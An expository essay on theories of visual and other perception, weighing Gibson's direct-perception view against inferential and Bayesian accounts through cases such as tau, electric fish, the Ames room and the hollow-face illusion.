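Optic flow depends on the observer's speed divided by distance, so it is the same if everything is twice as far away and the observer moves twice as fast. Flow can specify the direction of travel, but it cannot by itself give distances in metres or body lengths. The richer visual stimulus has therefore replaced one ambiguity with another, and the observer needs something to set the scale.

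Eye height can do this for an animal that walks on the ground, but a flying bumblebee has no fixed eye height. Yet bumblebees turn sideways to pass through gaps narrower than about two wingspans, and this ratio is much the same for large and small bees. Before going through a narrow gap, they hover in front of it and swing from side to side for up to about four seconds.

Warren and his colleagues derived a scale from this swinging. A hovering body that tilts slightly to one side accelerates in that direction in proportion to its tilt. A bee keeps its head upright, so it could sense the tilt through its neck. A bee that tilts 5 degrees moves sideways at about 8.6 cm per second after a tenth of a second. If an edge straight ahead then drifts at 57 degrees per second, the edge must be 8.6 cm away. The distances and directions of both edges give the width of the gap.

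The swinging makes it plausible that bees measure gaps this way, though the derivation shows only that they could. Measuring gaps this way also changes what counts as the stimulus, because light determines the size of the gap only when combined with the position of the neck. Gibson could accept this, since he thought of a sense as an active system, not a channel from one set of receptors. A theorist who thinks the brain combines the two signals could accept it too, and might call the process inference.

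### When will it arrive?

The psychologist David Lee proposed the best-known visual variable of this kind. It is called tau, and it is the angle an approaching object fills divided by the rate at which that angle grows. For a small angle, the angle is roughly the object's width divided by its distance, and its rate of growth is roughly width times speed divided by distance squared. When we divide the first by the second, the width cancels:

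tau = distance ÷ speed.

Tau is the visual angle an object fills divided by the rate at which that angle grows. If the object approaches at constant speed, tau is the time until contact. A ball 22 cm wide that is 10 m away and approaching at 5 m per second fills 0.022 radians and grows by 0.011 radians per second, so tau is 2 seconds. A car 1.8 m wide that is 30 m away and approaching at 15 m per second fills a larger angle that grows faster, but its tau is also 2 seconds. A person who detected tau could therefore prepare for either without knowing its size, distance or speed.

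There is some evidence that nervous systems detect tau. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* reports that people can notice differences in tau independently of the angle and its rate of growth, and that researchers have found neural mechanisms tuned to tau or similar quantities in several species, including pigeons.

But tau equals the remaining time only if the angle is small and the speed is constant, as *People Favour Imperfect Catching by Assuming a Stable World* points out. Suppose a ball is 20 m overhead and falling at 10 m per second. Its tau is 2 seconds, but it arrives after about 1.2 seconds because gravity keeps accelerating it. The viewer also has to be able to see the expansion, as *Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation among participants with age-related macular degeneration* notes. The car's image grows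 by about 1.7 degrees per second at 30 m but by only 0.07 at 150 m.

In 1996 Wann reviewed the studies usually cited as evidence for tau in natural tasks such as catching, and found serious flaws in the analysis or interpretation of many of them. In several cases the performers could have timed their movements by estimating relative distance instead. *Visually timed action* (1999) went further, arguing that evidence and formal analysis had conclusively shown the tau hypothesis to be false, and that tau is only one of many sources of information people use. *Temporal context shapes multicue integration in auditory time-to-contact judgments* (2026) reports systematic errors that tau does not explain, and says that distance, velocity, elapsed time and expectations from context also influence the judgments.

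These criticisms refute tau as a general account of timing but not the Information Hypothesis, because a Gibsonian can look for another variable that works for falling balls. They still make the inferential alternative more attractive. If people combine several imperfect signals with expectations and give more weight to the reliable ones, their timing begins to look like the Bayesian calculation that combined an expected distance of 10 m with a signal of 14 m.

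### Distance by electricity

The clearest case of specification in Warren's paper comes from an African fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, which finds its way by electricity. An organ in its tail produces brief, weak pulses that surround its body with an electric field. Nearby objects distort the field, and thousands of receptors in the skin register the changes. The fish can detect objects up to 12 cm away.

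An object alters the voltage over a patch of skin. Researchers call this effect the object's electric shadow. The shadow's peak strength depends on the object's distance, size and material, and the shadow is wider when the object is larger or farther away. A large near object and a small far one could therefore cast shadows of the same width. The 5.7-degree angle is ambiguous in a similar way, except that there the larger object is the farther one.

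Gerhard von der Emde and his colleagues found a quantity that avoids it, the steepest slope at the edge of the shadow divided by the height of the peak. This ratio decreases with distance and, at a given distance, is nearly the same for most objects, whatever their size, shape or material. The researchers trained fish to swim towards the nearer of two objects, and the fish's choices closely followed the ratio. Once the fish has the distance, it can also get the object's size from the width of the shadow.

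Metal spheres are an exception. A sphere produces a shallower slope relative to its peak than other objects do, so a sphere 3 cm away gives the same ratio as a cube 4.5 cm away. When the experimenters compared spheres with cubes, the fish's judgements shifted by the predicted 1.5 cm. An error that matches the prediction this closely is better evidence that the fish relied on the ratio than correct judgements are, since the fish could have reached those in some other way.

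Warren says the exception proves the rule, because perfect metal spheres are rare in African rivers. The ratio is useful because these spheres are rare, but relying on that rarity makes the fish more like the device that treated every object as if it stood 10 m away. Both follow a fixed rule that gives correct answers in suitable surroundings. The fish's rule suits its surroundings far better, since it works at many distances and for nearly everything the fish meets.

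### Good enough without specification

Some of Gibson's followers set a stricter standard than Warren does. Responding to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on direct perception, they held that each property corresponds to one pattern and each pattern to one perception. Rob Withagen and Anthony Chemero argued in 2009 that this standard does not fit what biologists know about evolution. Members of a species vary in how they use information, and a species can evolve a solution that is not the best one. Withagen and Chemero therefore expect animals to use many variables that do not specify what they perceive. They still regard perception as direct, but they treat directness as a matter of degree.

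A recent experiment on walking illustrates their point. When people walk forward while looking at a spot on the ground beside their path, the image on the retina rotates around that spot. In *Retinal curl as a functional signal for heading estimation*, Zorpala and López-Moliner (2026) showed this pattern to 12 people standing still in front of a large screen. The simulated path was straight, but participants reported that it curved away from the spot they were looking at. The error disappeared when the experimenters cancelled the rotation, and it changed direction when they reversed the rotation.

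The participants evidently relied on the rotation, which does not by itself specify where a person is going. Zorpala and López-Moliner think the brain has to scale it by gaze direction, eye height and walking speed. That combination might specify the path, and a Gibsonian could then claim it as another complex variable. But participants still made the error with more than ten seconds of dense flow on each trial. The researchers add that anyone can feel a similar drift by walking across an open space while looking to one side.

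If Withagen and Chemero are right, the hypothesis that every perceivable property has a pattern that specifies it is probably false. A bird that treats every red berry as ripe, and is right 19 times out of 20, perceives ripeness well enough to survive, although redness does not specify ripeness. So even in the bird's natural surroundings, the stimulus fits more than one state of the world, which is the first step of the argument. But the bird's response could be a simple habit, so this does not show that the bird makes an inference.

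### What existence proofs can show

Warren calls his cases "existence proofs". A convincing one needs a pattern that goes with a property throughout an animal's normal surroundings, and evidence that the animal uses the pattern. The electric fish and raised floor cases meet both requirements. The bumblebee case meets the first and gives good reason to expect the second. Warren's example of the narwhal, an Arctic whale with a long tusk, is weaker. Sea water becomes saltier beneath forming ice, and when researchers ran salty water over the tusks of six males, their heart rates rose by 15%. This indicates that the tusk senses salt, but does not establish that the whale perceives a frozen surface. Warren mentions that only about 15% of females have tusks, though they dive much as the males do.

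One case in which stimulation is rich enough is enough to refute the claim that it is always too poor. Theorists often make this general claim because they derive it from the geometry of images, not from studying what particular animals can detect. The examples of the fish's electric field and the ground under a pair of posts show that the derivation fails when theorists leave out the animal's surroundings.

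Even many such cases would not show that stimulation is always sufficient. Warren recommends starting with something an animal perceives successfully and then searching for the information that makes this possible. This is a sensible way to discover such information but a poor way to estimate how common it is. Researchers who find nothing also have less to publish. Most of the successes concern distance, size, direction or timing, which animals need to perceive as they move. Geometry and physics connect these properties closely to patterns of energy. It is much less obvious what pattern would specify that a face belongs to a friend one has not seen for twenty years, or that a pan on the stove is hot.

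## What do illusions and related experiments show?

If stimulation specified everything that people see, it would be hard to explain why they sometimes all misperceive something in the same way. Defenders of the inferential view have therefore studied illusions closely. If perception relies on an assumption that is usually true, it should go wrong when the assumption is false, and the error should show what the assumption was. But a regular error need not come from an assumption. Bathroom scales can read 2 kg too high every time without assuming anything about the person standing on them. And an assumption may be built into a mechanism, as rigidity is in Ullman's equations, without being represented.

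### A slanted room that looks square

The American scientist Adelbert Ames Jr. built his first distorted room in 1935. A viewer looks into it with one eye through a small hole and sees an ordinary rectangular room. If two people of the same height stand in the far corners, one looks much taller than the other, and they seem to grow and shrink as they change places.

Myrov, Gorina and colleagues, in *Understanding the geometrical properties of an Ames room*, worked out how the room does this from measurements that William Ittelson published in 1952. They start with an imaginary cube, about 108 cm along each side, with the hole in the middle of one wall. To turn the cube into the Ames room, one slides every point along its own line of sight from the hole. Points on the left wall move out to 1.5 times their original distance, and points on the right wall move in to 0.75 times. A point on the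 far wall that lies x cm to the right of centre ends up at

original distance × 108 ÷ (108 + 2x/3).

The left wall is now a square with 163 cm sides and the right wall a square with 81 cm sides, while the far wall slants at 33.7 degrees. Since every point is still on its original line of sight, the view through the hole is the same as before. A doll 30 cm tall in the left corner is 1.5 times as far away as it looks, so it looks 20 cm tall. The same doll in the right corner looks 40 cm tall.

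On the inferential reading, the viewer must assume that rooms are rectangular, because the light fits the slanted room just as well. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, replies that the room is not an illusion. No eye or machine could distinguish its light from that of a rectangular room, so he calls it a "facsimile" and thinks we should ask why rectangular rooms look rectangular. He answers that the parallel edges of floor and ceiling, the texture gradients and the shapes of the windows define the room's shape. He also pasted pictures of identical twins, at different sizes, into a photograph of an ordinary room. One twin looked like a giant and the other like a dwarf, even though the room had no slanted walls.

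Rogers is right that the slanted walls contribute nothing to what the viewer sees. But his question raises the same difficulty again, because the edges in the image define a rectangular room only if something rules out the slanted rooms that would produce the same edges.

### How many rooms fit the view

In 1988 the Swedish psychologist Sverker Runeson tried to explain what rules out distorted rooms that give the same view as a normal one. He imagined a cubical room in which the wall with the viewing hole is fixed and each of the other five panels can tilt about two axes. With ten possible settings on each axis, that gives 10 billion rooms. But to keep the view through the hole the same, tilting one panel requires a particular tilt of all the others. Only two of the ten axes remain free, which leaves 100 rooms. A room shaped at random would match a given view about once in 100 million times,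 and furniture would make a match far less likely. Runeson concluded that a perceptual system does not need to guard against such rooms, since they hardly ever occur unless somebody builds one on purpose.

The calculation alone does not remove the ambiguity, because each view still fits 100 rooms. If all 10 billion shapes were equally common, "rectangular" would be right only once in 100 times. It is nearly always right because rectangular rooms are much more common than they would be by chance. Even if only one room in a million were rectangular and the rest were spread evenly over the other shapes, a view that fits a rectangular room would come from that room about 100 times as often as from all 99 slanted rooms together. Runeson's argument depends on this fact about the environment, which a Bayesian would express as a prior. The disagreement is over whether the perceiver has to hold that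 prior.

The philosopher Ken Aizawa discussed the calculation in a blog post, *Runeson, Nomic Constraints, and Coincidences* (2010). A defender of Gibson replied in the comments that the improbability of slanted rooms matters while the mechanism is developing but plays no part in seeing. Aizawa was willing to accept this for the Ames room but doubted that it would work in general. A book on a table could be hiding a hole, and a disc with a notch cut out looks whole when a chip covers the notch. Such cases don't need careful construction, because partly hidden objects are common and some of them do have a piece missing.

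Runeson also argued that if each new way of faking a view proved that perceivers hold an assumption against it, perceivers would already have to hold assumptions against fakes that nobody has invented yet. This would be absurd if each fake required a separate assumption, but a single preference for right angles excludes all 99 slanted rooms, including those nobody has built.

The Ames room shows that vision relies on a regularity, because viewers see one particular room out of the many that could produce the same image. It is not evidence that viewers represent the regularity, because a visual system whose connections turned certain converging lines into a level floor would make the same mistake.

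### What exploring the room changes

In 1986, William Gehringer and Edward Engel tested whether the illusion goes away when people can look properly. They placed discs in the two back corners of an Ames room, one twice as far from the viewer as the other, and asked people to match the discs for size. Someone completely fooled by the illusion would match a 30 mm disc in the near corner with a 60 mm disc in the far one.

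| Viewing conditions | Average error | Share of the full illusion |
|---|---|---|
| One eye, head still | 21.6 mm | 72% |
| Both eyes, head free to move | 7 mm | 23% |
| Free to walk around | 2.6 mm | 9% |

Gehringer and Engel took the last row as evidence against Gibson. The remaining error was statistically reliable, and on their reading his theory predicted no error once people had full access to the room. Runeson thought this unfair, because Gibson had said that a person who explores the room will notice that it is crooked, not that they will match small discs exactly. Runeson also pointed out that the misleading information built into the room is still there when the viewer stands up. Movement and the second eye add correct information that conflicts with it, so some error may remain.

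Most of the evidence in the table favours Gibson, since nine-tenths of the effect disappears. But Runeson's explanation of the rest must also account for how much each source of information counts when two disagree. Runeson left that to experiment and to the skill of the individual perceiver, whereas a Bayesian theory predicts that the more reliable source will count for more.

Later reports are less favourable to the ecological side. Rogers expected that looking with both eyes would reveal the room's true shape, but he found that the differences between the two eyes' views did not override the perspective. His result may differ from Gehringer and Engel's because his concerns the shape of the room and theirs concerns the size of discs inside it.

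The rooms may also differ. Myrov and colleagues complain that many articles apply Ames's name to rooms of other shapes. Some have floors and ceilings that aren't flat, and a few could not produce the image of a rectangular room from any position. A 1974 cross-cultural study used one of these few, and its results matched neither of the theories it tested. Gibson held that the illusion weakens once a person has seen the room with both eyes from several places, while Ittelson reported that it comes back as soon as the person closes one eye. Myrov and colleagues suggest that Gibson may have used a faulty room, where bends in the floor would have revealed the distortion. An experimenter who finds a weak illusion therefore has to check the room's shape before drawing conclusions from the result.

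### The ecological account of illusion

Gibson wrote in 1979 that "only the eye considered as a fixed camera can be deceived" and that the visual system with its two eyes cannot. On this view, illusions result from restricted viewing and show what people do when an experimenter removes the information they normally use. Rogers accepts much of this, and lists line drawings, brief flashes and isolated spots of light in a dark room among the displays that may reveal little about everyday vision.

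Some perceptions may seem like illusions only because we judge them by the wrong standard. A pale chessboard square in shadow can send the eye as much light as a darker square outside the shadow, yet people see the shadowed square as paler. They are right about the squares themselves, and their answer counts as an error only if they are supposed to be judging the amount of light.

Favela and Chemero, who defend direct perception, want to give up the words "veridical" and "illusory". They hold that perceiving produces no inner representation that could match or fail to match the world, and that what an animal perceives results from its capacities and the conditions it is in. A straight stick partly in water always looks bent to a healthy human eye, and a person who pulls it out can see that it is straight. A gannet, a seabird that dives for fish, has eyes that can allow for the bending of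 light at the surface, so the stick would look different to it.

That description fits the stick in water well, because the water bends the light before it reaches the viewer. It helps less with the Ames room. Every theory of perception can agree that what people see depends on their capacities and their conditions, and Helmholtz would count the ability to draw conclusions from past cases among those capacities.

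Greif (2019), in *Affording Illusions?*, keeps the word "illusion" within the ecological approach but distinguishes illusions from misperceived affordances. Someone who misperceives an affordance is wrong about what they can do, as when they step onto ice that will not hold them. An illusion about size or shape need not cause such a mistake, and Greif argues that some illusions help an animal to see correctly what it can do. If so, an experimenter who asks only how a thing looks may record an error even though the perceiver would have acted successfully.

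### A mask that turns to follow the viewer

The hollow-face illusion is hard to reconcile with the claim that illusions come from restricted viewing, because people see it in good light, with both eyes, while walking about. When someone looking at a mask like Gregory's moves to one side, the face still appears to bulge and seems to swivel to follow them.

In *The turn of the dice*, Rogers and Hughes (2023) explain the swivelling by geometry. As a viewer moves to the right past a real hollow mask, the parts of its image in the eye shift relative to one another. A stationary hollow mask and a bulging face turning to the right would both produce these shifts. The two interpretations are a shape and its near–far reflection, the same pair that Ullman's theorem leaves open. For small movements, the bulging face should appear to turn through twice the angle the viewer moves around the mask, so a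 viewer who moves 10 degrees should see it turn by about 20.

People walking past objects could in principle resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the objects stay still. But people readily see the face turn, so Rogers and Hughes conclude that vision makes no such assumption. This weakens the reply that movement by itself makes the stimulus unambiguous, since stepping towards an object helps only a viewer who treats the object as stationary.

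The second eye does help, but only at close range. When eyes 6 cm apart look at the rim of a mask 2 m away, the angle between their lines of sight is about 0.07 degrees larger than when they look at a point 8 cm deeper. At 50 cm the difference is nearly 1 degree. Rogers and Hughes observed the effect of distance with a sculpture by Hughes, a pair of hollow dice that look solid. Several dozen people at a conference walked towards it from 3 or 4 m away. With one eye closed, most still saw solid dice until they were within about 50 cm, whereas those using both eyes typically saw that the dice were hollow from 100 to 150 cm away. Most observers could get closer to a hollow face than to the dice before the illusion ended.

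Making the view poorer strengthens the hollow-face illusion, as Gibson would expect. In *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*, Koessler and Hill (2015) had people look through pinholes, which remove most of the blur that normally indicates distance. The pinholes made people more likely to see a bulging face. This effect was at least as large as that of closing one eye, and the two effects added together. Tinted glasses that dimmed the view just as much did not have this effect.

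So restriction makes the illusion stronger but isn't needed to produce it. Gibson's claim that the two-eyed visual system cannot be deceived is false for anyone standing 2 m from a mask. Rogers and Hughes still prefer to call this conflicting information rather than an illusion. They say the perspective painted on some of Hughes's other works is strong enough to outweigh the difference between the eyes' views. But a hollow face has hardly any perspective, and they attribute its appearance to shading and the visual system's bias towards seeing things as convex. Because that bias is not in the light, their account starts from the available information but still has to add something from the perceiver.

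Part of what the perceiver adds applies to objects in general. Hill and Bruce found in the 1990s that hollow moulds of unfamiliar objects also look convex, which fits a world where most solid things bulge outwards. Knowledge of faces seems to contribute too, since, as Gregory argued, the illusion is stronger when the mask is upright. A Bayesian can combine both kinds of knowledge and also explain the effect of distance. Suppose the odds for a convex face are 1,000 to 1 before the visual system compares the two eyes' views. At 2 m, that comparison might favour a hollow face by 20 to 1, which leaves odds of 50 to 1 for a convex one. At 50 cm, it might favour a hollow face by 100,000 to 1, and the mask would look hollow.

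These numbers are made up, and a simple preference of fixed strength would work equally well. The preference has to be stronger for upright faces, so something in the visual system must respond differently to them. It could do that without storing any statement about the shape of noses.

### A quick hand and a slow one

An experiment on flicking movements shows that the visual system does receive information about the hollow. Króliczak, Heard and colleagues (2006), in *Dissociation of perception and action unmasked by the hollow-face illusion*, stuck a small magnet on the forehead or cheek of a mask and asked eight people to flick it off as fast as they could. One mask bulged out in front of a plate and the other receded behind it by the same amount. To maintain the illusion at arm's length, the experimenters lit the hollow mask from below and put a blurring lens over one of the viewer's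 eyes. The viewers wore goggles that turned opaque as soon as the finger started moving, so nobody could correct a movement by watching it.

When people marked on paper where the magnet was, they put it in front of the plate, as they would for a normal face. When they flicked at it, they reached behind the plate, to where it really was. For the magnet on the forehead, the finger ended about 7 cm beyond where people saw it. The path of the hand differed from that for a normal face from the start, so people were not simply pushing forward until they hit something.

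The same people also pointed slowly at the magnet, taking about 1.7 seconds compared with half a second for a flick, and their fingers stopped in front of the plate. Króliczak and colleagues attribute the difference to two pathways in the brain, a fast one that guides the hand using current sensory signals and another that builds the conscious picture with the help of stored knowledge.

The experiment had only eight participants, and their flicks were not very accurate. They missed the magnet about half the time on the illusory face, and about 30% of the time even when they saw the hollow mask as hollow. But misses of a centimetre or so are too small to explain a difference of 7 cm, and the flicks did not improve with practice, so the participants had probably not learned a trick.

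*Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?* describes an earlier study in which Hartung and colleagues had people reach for the nose or cheek of virtual faces. The participants' hands followed the illusion, going to where the features appeared to be. Króliczak and colleagues replied that these movements may have been slow and deliberate, like those in their own pointing task, though Hartung's study did not report how long the movements took.

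Researchers also still disagree about what guides the quick hand. Króliczak and colleagues proposed vergence, the angle by which the two eyes turn inwards to look at the same point. They mentioned a further experiment in which flicks made with one eye closed fell well short. But Hoffmann and Sebald (2007) reported that the illusion affects vergence too. If the eyes turn towards where the face appears to be, their angle can't guide the hand to where the mask really is, so some difference between the two eyes' views must guide it instead.

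Whichever signal it is, the result is awkward for both sides. The stimulus carried enough information to guide a quick finger movement into the hollow, yet people saw a bulging face, so a shortage of information doesn't explain the illusion. An ecological psychologist can say that perception serves action and that the quick action was roughly right, but this doesn't explain the slow pointing, which is also an action and went to the wrong place.

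### Learning by touch where the light comes from

People usually rely on an assumption that light comes from above when they see a shaded disc as a bump or a dent. In *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst (2004) tested whether experience could change the assumed direction. They showed people shaded discs at different angles and recorded which ones looked like bumps. Someone who assumes the light comes from straight overhead should see a bump whenever the disc's bright edge is within 90 degrees of the top. The angle at which bumps give way to dents therefore shows which light direction each person's visual system relies on.

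The experimenters then let people touch the shapes with a device that pushed back against the finger. People felt the shape each disc would have had if the light came from 30 degrees away from the direction they had been assuming. When they judged discs by sight alone again, the direction they assumed had moved towards the one that matched what they had felt. For example, a disc whose bright edge is 100 degrees clockwise from the top looks like a dent to someone who assumes the light is overhead. If the assumed light moved the whole 30 degrees clockwise, the edge would be only 70 degrees from it, and the disc would look like a bump.

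Adams and her colleagues also asked people, before and after the training, to judge how light or dark an object's surfaces were. The training shifted these judgements too, although nobody touched anything during that task. An altered estimate of where the light is would affect both these judgements and those about the discs. The disc results alone could be explained much more simply. People might have learned which discs feel like bumps, one angle at a time, without changing what they assumed about light, as Berkeley would have expected. But a list of learned pairs such as "bright on the right, bump" does not include any information about which surface is paler, so it would not explain the change in the lightness judgements.

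This is better evidence for a represented assumption than either the room or the mask, because two processes seem to use the same quantity. It is not conclusive, because both tasks might depend on one early stage that responds to the direction of shading. Training could then have changed that stage, and so affected both tasks, without anything representing the light.

A perceiver with an adjustable estimate should also be able to use different estimates in different contexts. Iona Kerrigan and Wendy Adams (2013), in *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, trained people with red and green light that came from different directions, and the participants learned to judge shapes by the direction that went with each colour. One could again describe this as a set of connections with a switch. But the more the judgements change with the circumstances as knowledge of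 the light would require, the less the switch differs from a stored estimate.

Ecological psychologists reply that the discs provide too little information. Outdoors, cast shadows, the bright side of every tree and often the sun show where the light is, so a person would seldom need to assume it. Ecological psychologists would also say that touch taught the participants to use the shading differently, and that Gibson's theory predicts this kind of learning. Both points are fair, but the first implies that people do rely on something else when information is lacking, and the second doesn't explain why learning about bumps should affect judgements of lightness.

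### Slow motion at low contrast

A pattern of faint grey stripes usually appears to drift more slowly than a pattern of black and white stripes moving at the same speed. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (2002), Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained this by a prior that favours slow speeds. Low contrast makes the measurement of speed less certain, so the prior pulls the estimate further towards zero.

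If both uncertainties follow the bell curve, the calculation is the one used earlier for distance in fog, with the expectation set at zero. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 4 degrees per second and the pattern moves at 5. With high contrast the measurement might have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is

5 × 16 ÷ (16 + 1) = 4.7 degrees per second.

With low contrast the standard deviation might be 3, which brings the estimate down to 3.2.

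The theory's main attraction is that the same prior also explains errors of direction. Weiss and his colleagues studied a thin, slanted diamond moving sideways. People see it move sideways at high contrast, but diagonally at low contrast. When a straight edge is seen alone, its motion along its own length is invisible, so what we see fits many different motions. The slowest of them is at right angles to the edge. If an edge tilted by 45 degrees moves sideways at 10 degrees per second, a diagonal motion at 7.1 degrees per second would look the same. All four edges of a thin diamond have nearly the same tilt, so the slow diagonal motion nearly fits them all, and at low contrast this approximate fit is enough. The edges of a fat diamond differ more in tilt, so no slow diagonal motion fits them all well, and people see the true direction even at low contrast.

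Peter Thompson, Kevin Brooks and Stephen Hammett (2006) reported a problem for the theory in *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast*. Low contrast makes slow patterns look slower, but when more than roughly eight stripes pass per second, faint stripes can look faster than bold ones. The prior in the example cannot produce this. For a pattern moving at 20 degrees per second, it gives an estimate of 18.8 at high contrast and 12.8 at low contrast. Changing the shape of the prior won't help, because any preference for slow speeds lowers an uncertain estimate or leaves it unchanged. A Bayesian could suppose that low contrast also distorts the measurement itself at high speeds. But then the distortion explains the result rather than the prior, and a distortion might explain the slowing as well.

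Hammett, Thompson and others have proposed a mechanism of that sort, in which the visual system gets speed from the ratio between two channels, one that responds best to slow change and one that responds best to fast change. If a loss of contrast weakens the two unequally, and the imbalance depends on speed, the ratio can fall for slow patterns and rise for fast ones. This mechanism produces a bias without any assumption that things mostly move slowly. However, it does not obviously explain the diamond, which the slow-speed prior explains well. At present, the evidence fits a prior for some motion displays and a plain bias for others.

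If low contrast makes everything look slower, drivers in fog should underestimate their speed and go too fast. *Foggy perception slows us down*, by Paolo Pretto, Jean-Pierre Bresciani and colleagues (2012), tested this in a driving simulator. People did underestimate their speed when the whole scene lost contrast equally. But real fog hides distant things more than near ones, and when the simulator copied this, people overestimated their speed and slowed down. An experimenter who had studied only evenly faded displays would have predicted the opposite of what drivers do, which is the mistake that Gibson's followers warn about.

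## Can detecting information replace inference?

Suppose that a ratio of two angles specifies the width of a gap, measured in eye heights, as Warren and Whang proposed, and that walkers use it. The walker must still get from the ratio, which is a property of the light at the eye, to the width of the gap. Gibson held that perceivers pick up the information in the light, and Michaels and Carello wrote that perceivers "need only detect that information, not elaborate it". In 1980 and 1981, Gibson's critics and followers argued over whether picking up information could explain what other theories explain by inference.

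### Shoes and Leonardos

In *How direct is visual perception?*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) first argued that Gibson's theory explains nothing if any property can count as an invariant and any process can count as picking one up. A psychologist asked how people recognise something could then always answer that they pick up the property of being that thing. People would recognise shoes by picking up the property of being a shoe, which all shoes and only shoes have. Likewise, the art historian Bernard Berenson would have told real Leonardos from fakes by picking up the property of having been painted by Leonardo.

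Fodor and Pylyshyn did not think Gibson would accept such answers, so they searched his writings for a rule that excludes them. He says that people perceive "ecological" properties, but he identifies these as the properties that animals like us can perceive, which doesn't exclude the shoe. He also says that people perceive whatever their perceptual systems respond to. His list of the visual system's parts, from the lens to the moving body, leaves out the brain. If we add the brain, the system responds to everything people can see, including shoes.

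A more promising rule would limit pickup to properties that appear in laws of nature. In 1981, all mammals had hearts and all had been born before 1982, but only the first fact gave a reason to expect the same of later mammals. The rule excludes the property of being painted by Leonardo, since that property appears in no law. But it also seems to exclude most affordances, which is a problem for Gibson. Laws describe how an apple's shape and surface affect light, but being edible does not give apples, oysters and bread any common effect on light.

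The argument works well against the bare claim that perception is the pickup of invariants, but less well against a researcher who names a particular pattern and tests it. Warren and Whang's ratio could have failed the test when they raised the floor, and the electric fish might have ignored the slope of the electric shadow. Where nobody can name a pattern, as with recognizing a friend's face after twenty years apart, "people pick up the information" is still no better than the answer about the shoe.

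### What the eye responds to

Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that inferential theories have a similar problem. Inferences need premises, and a perceiver can't infer all of them, so some part of the perceiver must respond to the world without inference. They called such a part a transducer. In engineering, a transducer converts a signal from one physical form to another, as a microphone turns sound into an electric current. That definition is too loose for psychology, because a person who says "shoe" whenever a shoe appears would count as a transducer for shoes.

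They therefore also required that a transducer for a property keep responding to it when an experimenter separates it from everything that normally comes with it. People see an object when a hologram supplies only the light that would come from it, and they see nothing when the object is present but the lamp is off. So the visual system has transducers for properties of light but none for the layout of a room.

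Something must then connect the light with the room. Gibson held that the light contains information about the room, but Fodor and Pylyshyn could find nothing in his idea of information except correlation. A correlation holds between kinds of situation, and nobody can detect it in a single glance. An animal instead detects a feature of the light that happens to be informative, and it may do so without learning anything. For example, a bird flies into a window although the same light would show a person that the window is there. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the perceiver must represent the correlation and reason from it. They called inference "literally, the only one in the field" among proposals for how the perceiver gets from the light to the room.

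They did concede one of Gibson's main points, that transducers can respond to more than points of light at single instants. A speedometer responds to speed without remembering two positions and comparing them, so the eye might respond to a gradient or a flow in the same way. How large a stretch of space and time a transducer can cover is an empirical question. The concession removes one traditional reason for thinking that perceivers need memory to see motion.

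But a large enough sample of light could make Gibson's theory trivial again, since all the light in the universe throughout history might well determine everything there is to see. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore asked what the "effective stimulus" was, meaning the stretch of stimulation that causes a particular perception. They cited work on speech by the psychologist Richard Warren (not the Warren of the Information Hypothesis). If a cough replaces the "t" in a recording of "determine", people hear the whole word with a cough in the background. The same cough can stand in for the "k" in "escape". A Gibsonian could say that the effective stimulus is the whole word and not the cough, but would then have to explain why people recognise the cough as the same sort of sound when they hear it alone.

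Gibson's followers answered that animals in natural surroundings can almost always look further. That answer is good for someone walking round a table but poor for a listener who has just heard a word the speaker will not repeat.

### The sailor and the star

Fodor and Pylyshyn's last objection concerns what people see things as. In their example, Smith is lost at sea on a foggy evening when the sky clears and he sees the Pole Star. If he sees it as the Pole Star, he knows which way is north and heads for port. If he takes it for a firefly, he is still lost, though the light is the same.

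Gibson could say that one object has several properties and that a perceiver picks up one and not another. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the example of Venus, which people have called both the Morning Star and the Evening Star. Whatever correlates with the Morning Star also correlates with the Evening Star, because they are the same planet. Correlation therefore can't explain why someone responds to Venus as one and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the difference must lie in how people represent the planet.

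This is their strongest argument about recognition and belief, because what Smith does next depends on what he takes the star to be. It is less obvious that someone who turns their shoulders to fit through a narrow doorway has to see the doorway as anything.

### Ullman's test for directness

Ullman (1980), in *Against Direct Perception*, had already attacked the theory on other grounds. He argued that mental processes are computations on internal representations, and he proposed that a process is direct only if no way of breaking it into steps helps to explain it. A psychologist might count the knee jerk as direct, because they can describe the tap and the kick and leave the nerves in between to a physiologist.

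Detecting information does not replace inference when people see a shape in moving dots. Ullman's theorem assumes that the dots have already been matched between views, and four identical dots in three views can be matched in 24 × 24, or 576, ways. Matching the dots and recovering the shape are best treated as separate steps because they can go wrong separately. A viewer could match the dots wrongly, or match them correctly but see the mirror image of the true shape.

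So the light can specify a shape even though recovering the shape takes a good deal of work. Fodor and Pylyshyn drew the same lesson from Ullman's results. They suggested that the visual system contains "compiled" detectors, which run automatically, regardless of what the person believes. These would seem direct but would consist of smaller steps. One sign of such steps is that people notice how the parts of a pattern are related. They hear that "ba" differs from "pa" as "bo" differs from "po", which a set of unrelated detectors for whole syllables would not explain. Pylyshyn later returned, in *Cognitive Impenetrability of Vision*, to whether people see as they do only because of their stimulation and built-in visual system.

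Ullman's criterion counts against the idea that perception happens in a single step, but it does not show that the steps are inferences. Digestion also has stages that biologists can study separately, and none of them is an inference.

### Laws for snails and sharks

Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn in the same journal volume. They argued that laws of nature, which they called ecological laws, connect patterns of light with properties of the environment at the scale on which animals live. They denied that the light merely correlates with the environment.

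Their idea of a law came from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a law relates properties, not collections of things. It is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. Suppose that all diamonds, and nothing else, are mined in a rock called kimberlite. Then everything mined in kimberlite has a refractive index of 2.419, but this is not a law, because being mined there has no effect on how a thing bends light. So two properties can belong to exactly the same things even though only one of them is part of a law.

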